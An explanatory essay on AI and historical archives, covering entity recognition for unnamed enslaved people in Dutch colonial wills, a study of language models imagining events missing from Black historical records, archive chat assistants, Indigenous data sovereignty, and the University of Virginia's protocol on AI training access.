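Many archives hold records of people whom nobody can find, such as those omitted from the nineteenth-century index to the Dutch wills. Entity recognition software marks mentions of people, places and organisations in a text. Ordinary versions look for names, so they can miss enslaved people in colonial records, because clerks often didn't name them.

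Luthra and colleagues therefore had annotators mark unnamed people too, using words such as *slaaf* (slave) as clues. One will, for example, mentions an unnamed male slave released with 300 riksdollars. Annotators also labelled each person's gender, legal status and role in the will when the text gave them. They labelled 2,193 pages, about 4% of the collection, and the researchers trained programs to label text the same way.

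The best program found only 59% of the people, places and organisations that the annotators had marked, even when an approximate match counted as correct. About 69% of what it marked was right. A descendant could therefore miss an ancestor whom a will mentions once. If the will mentions the ancestor three times and the program's misses are independent, the chance of finding at least one mention rises to 93%, but the program could easily miss all three on a badly written page.

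Other projects are trying to find events as well as people. *ROBE* (2026) describes a search for rare events in the same company's archives. A record of violence, for example, might contain only a noun or adjective that implies it, without stating who did what. The researchers had only 280 annotated pages for training and 18 for testing.

Even with its errors, the software gives a descendant a much better chance of finding an ancestor than an index that lists only European men. But Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that it could create dubious new categories. A database that sorts people by the legal status their owners gave them repeats the owners' view of them, even if it is meant to help their descendants. Entity recognition also can't recover what any of these people thought, because the notaries didn't write it down.

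### Filling gaps with plausible stories

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to suggest what might be missing from an archive. They took the idea from Hartman's critical fabulation, in which a historian imagines what the archive omits and makes clear that she is imagining. They argue that a model's tendency to invent plausible detail could be useful if existing evidence limits what it can invent. A model could also read far more of an archive than a historian can.

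They tested this on the Black Writing and Thought Collection, 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times, including letters, speeches, interviews and trial transcripts. To rule out simple recall, they searched the public training data of the model OLMo-2 for every sentence in the collection. They removed documents with at least 100 matches, about a fifth of the collection. From the rest, they picked 156 "hidden figures", people who appear in at least three documents but whose names occur fewer than 100 times in OLMo-2's training data.

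OpenAI's o3 model generated a timeline for each person from the documents about them, typically with six events of one sentence each. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 timelines. They judged 98.3% of the events correct, but found that a third of the timelines left out at least one of the most significant events in the person's life.

The researchers then hid one event at a time, gave a model the rest of the timeline and the date range of the gap, and asked for the missing sentence. A program counted the answer as correct if it was similar enough to the hidden event, giving more weight to the shape of the story than to its subject. They set the similarity threshold to match the judgements of one history undergraduate as closely as possible.

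GPT-5-chat did best, scoring 51.0% with the basic instructions and 59.7% with the most helpful instructions and a hint about the type of event. Most other models stayed below 50%. Scores also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. One OLMo-2 model scored 58.8% with one set and 24.5% with another, given the same hint. At least ten of the models failed on 59.1% of the events, so asking a second model would often not help.

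The program might accept an invented event that resembles the hidden one but gets details wrong, so a score of 59.7% doesn't mean that six in ten inventions were true. For example, if the hidden event was that a woman opened a school in Macon, the program might accept the model's answer that she began teaching at a church in Savannah.

The models did best on roles such as jobs and offices (44.8% on average) and worst on what people thought or felt (24.9%), which is the kind of thing Hartman most wanted to know about women like Venus. The test was also easier than filling a real gap in one respect, because somebody had recorded every hidden event, so the models' guesses could be scored. A guess about an event that left no record can't be.

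The main objection to critical confabulation is that readers can mistake invented details for historical record. Hartman labelled her imagined scene and then abandoned it, but a sentence that a model adds to a timeline looks like the rest. If a museum posts it online without a label, a crawler may collect it, and a later model could learn it as fact. Sui and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and say it still needs ethical safeguards and a way to track each claim's source. Until those exist, the safest use is private. A historian could ask for five possible events, look for each one in the archive, and publish only what they find.

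### Archive assistants and "instant history"

Several archives now offer chat assistants that answer questions using the archives' own documents. The assistant searches an index of digitised records, passes the most relevant ones to a language model and returns an answer with references. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi discuss examples at the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg, and a pilot at the US National Archives that was presented as an "Expert Archivist".

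They object to what these tools promise. The European Parliament told citizens that its historical archives "now speak directly" to them, and Anthropic, whose model the Parliament uses, advertised that discovery would take seconds instead of weeks. One LinkedIn commenter was pleased that history was finally available without anyone filtering it. But the Parliament's assistant used at most 10 documents per question, selected from 75,000 checked files out of 1.5 million. Someone who reads a confident summary has no reason to suspect that it draws from only 5% of the files, or that the archive contains only what officials chose to keep.

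Finn and Khosrowi suggest that archives state how many documents an assistant can search, separate finding records from interpreting them, and call the result a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. These changes are easy to make and defend. The evidence that the assistants mislead people is weaker because it consists mainly of marketing copy, a few public comments and studies of other chatbots. Finn and Khosrowi accept that people misunderstood archives long before chatbots existed, but they think the assistants make the problem worse.

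They see value in the search itself, and so would the old woman's family. A keyword search for "basin" would miss the nurse's notebook if she had written "bowl", but an assistant that searches by meaning might find it, provided somebody had digitised the notebook first.

### Whether a few documents change what a model knows

Even if the county archive scanned the notebook and every developer included it in the next corpus, Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that it might make little difference. BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, so doubling them from ten to twenty would add about three points. Newer models store obscure facts much better than BLOOM did, but those facts came from Wikipedia, which developers routinely include in training data and many websites copy.

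With retrieval, one copy of the notebook is enough, as long as a search finds it and puts the relevant page in the model's input. The reader can open the page and check it, and an archive can correct it or take it down. Retrieval is clearly the better method for a particular fact about a particular village.

Retrieval has two limits. A retrieved page affects only the conversation it is retrieved in. If a pupil asks a general question about childbirth in the 1950s and the assistant doesn't search, the answer will still be about hospitals. Retrieval also can't easily supply a skill. A few pages of Taishanese won't enable a program that has never learned it to understand an elder's interview. Learning a language or dialect requires training on large amounts of speech and text. Communities therefore face a harder choice about sharing their language than about sharing their stories, which they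 can share one page at a time.

### Communities that refuse

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. *Memory Without Origin* (Lo, 2026) cites one statement of it, the CARE principles, as giving communities rights over their records regardless of who holds the papers or the copyright. Communities have good reason to want such rights, because colonial officials recorded people in order to tax, convert or sell them, without giving them any say.

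Te Hiku acts on this principle. It released its speech recogniser under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, and its agreement with RNZ forbids reusing the recordings in any way the parties have not agreed to. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan decided against publishing a model of a Māori voice and is discussing with three tribes how they might look after it. By contrast, a call for applications listed by fundsforNGOs required projects funded by Masakhane's hub to release their data and models under open licences. Open data lets a small laboratory in Lagos build on others' work, but it also lets a large foreign company do so without asking, so neither policy suits every community.

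People within a community disagree too. One of the five elders in Wong and colleagues' project wanted the recordings released only after death, while another wanted anyone to be able to use them without asking. The old woman might be glad to have the basin remembered and the midwife's daughter might be horrified, so asking only one of them would not give an archive the village's consent.

Adding the nurse's notebook to the data also raises a privacy concern, because it probably names mothers who lost babies, and their other children may still be alive. Changing the names may not protect their privacy, since a model that can combine scattered details could make the mothers easier to identify.

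These objections are stronger for training than for most other uses because training is hard to undo. Lo points out that once a developer has trained a model on a document, it is usually impossible to isolate the document's influence, remove it on request or prove that it has gone. The developer could train a new model without the document, but that would be very expensive, and copies of the old model might stay in use.

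Adding missing experiences carelessly could also create new gaps. In *The Cost of Open by Default in the AI Era*, Metz describes a donor contract that would require an institution to protect the donated material from AI training. Institutions can't currently guarantee that, and Metz worries that people will stop donating their papers.

Refusal also has a drawback. If the women of the village keep their accounts out of every corpus, the training data will still contain the health inspector's report, and models will keep describing the midwife in his words. This is a reason to ask the women again and offer them better terms, but it doesn't entitle anyone to take their accounts without permission.

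### The Virginia protocol

In January 2026 the University of Virginia's head librarian proposed a way for archives to set such terms. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) rules out access for "irreversible models" unless the developer can trace the model's outputs to particular items in the archive and the archive has a contract that lets it stop further use. By default, archives that adopt the protocol may allow search tools that leave the documents in their control and small models that they can shut down, but they refuse requests to train general-purpose commercial models.

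The protections depend on contracts signed before anyone hands over the material. If an archive withdraws permission, a company must stop using the material in new training, testing and search. The archive can also seek the destruction of a model trained mainly on its collection. Lo concedes that a company is unlikely to agree to destroy a large commercial model, so in that case the archive can only prevent new uses. The protocol includes sample wording for donors. The standard clause permits the archive's own AI search tools, and a stricter one forbids any AI use without the donor's written consent.

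beSpacific's *Archiving with AI* reports that AI companies are offering to pay for digitisation, which makes this somewhat urgent for archives. An underfunded archive may find such an offer hard to refuse. Lo recommends negotiating the scanning separately from the training rights. Otherwise, an archive that lets the company keep copies and use them as it likes gives away the training rights too, perhaps before anyone there has thought about AI.

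In Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026), Dave Hansen argues against the protocol. Archives exist to give people access, he writes, and they don't make biographers promise to use the papers in ways the archivist likes. He accepts restrictions on particular records that could hurt someone, but not a rule that depends on the reader's technology. He notes that current methods can only estimate how much one document influenced a model's answer, so a demand for reliable tracing amounts to a ban. Complicated contracts could easily stop a small research group but would do little to stop a company with a legal department.

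In *Memory Without Origin*, Lo replies that letting someone read a document and letting a company train on it are different decisions. An archive can close a reading room or take down a web page, but it can't recall a trained model. Lo agrees that no current general-purpose model can meet the tracing requirement, but argues that archives should keep the standard high and refuse when a step can't be undone.

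They therefore agree on the facts but disagree about the default. Lo has the better argument for oral histories and private papers. An elder who agreed to a podcast didn't agree to commercial training, and the archive can't make up for that by asking for forgiveness afterwards. Hansen's worry is stronger for old business ledgers that could harm nobody. The protocol allows documented exceptions, but an archive with few staff may never make them.

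A milder agreement, the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), already commits the institutions that sign it to prefer retrieval, keep digitisation funding separate from training rights and share general information about the requests they receive. They apply "a presumption against approval" to broad commercial training where they can't keep meaningful control, but each remains free to decide. Lo launched it with 11 other universities, according to The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material*. The agreement runs for 12 months from 3 April 2026, and the signatories are due to meet by February 2027 to decide whether to renew it.

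Archives can also publish descriptions of their records without an agreement with an AI company. The county archive could keep the pages of the nurse's notebook offline and publish a catalogue entry stating that the notebook exists and describes home births in the hill villages. An assistant that found the entry would have a reason not to tell the old woman that no record survives, and her granddaughter would know where to ask.
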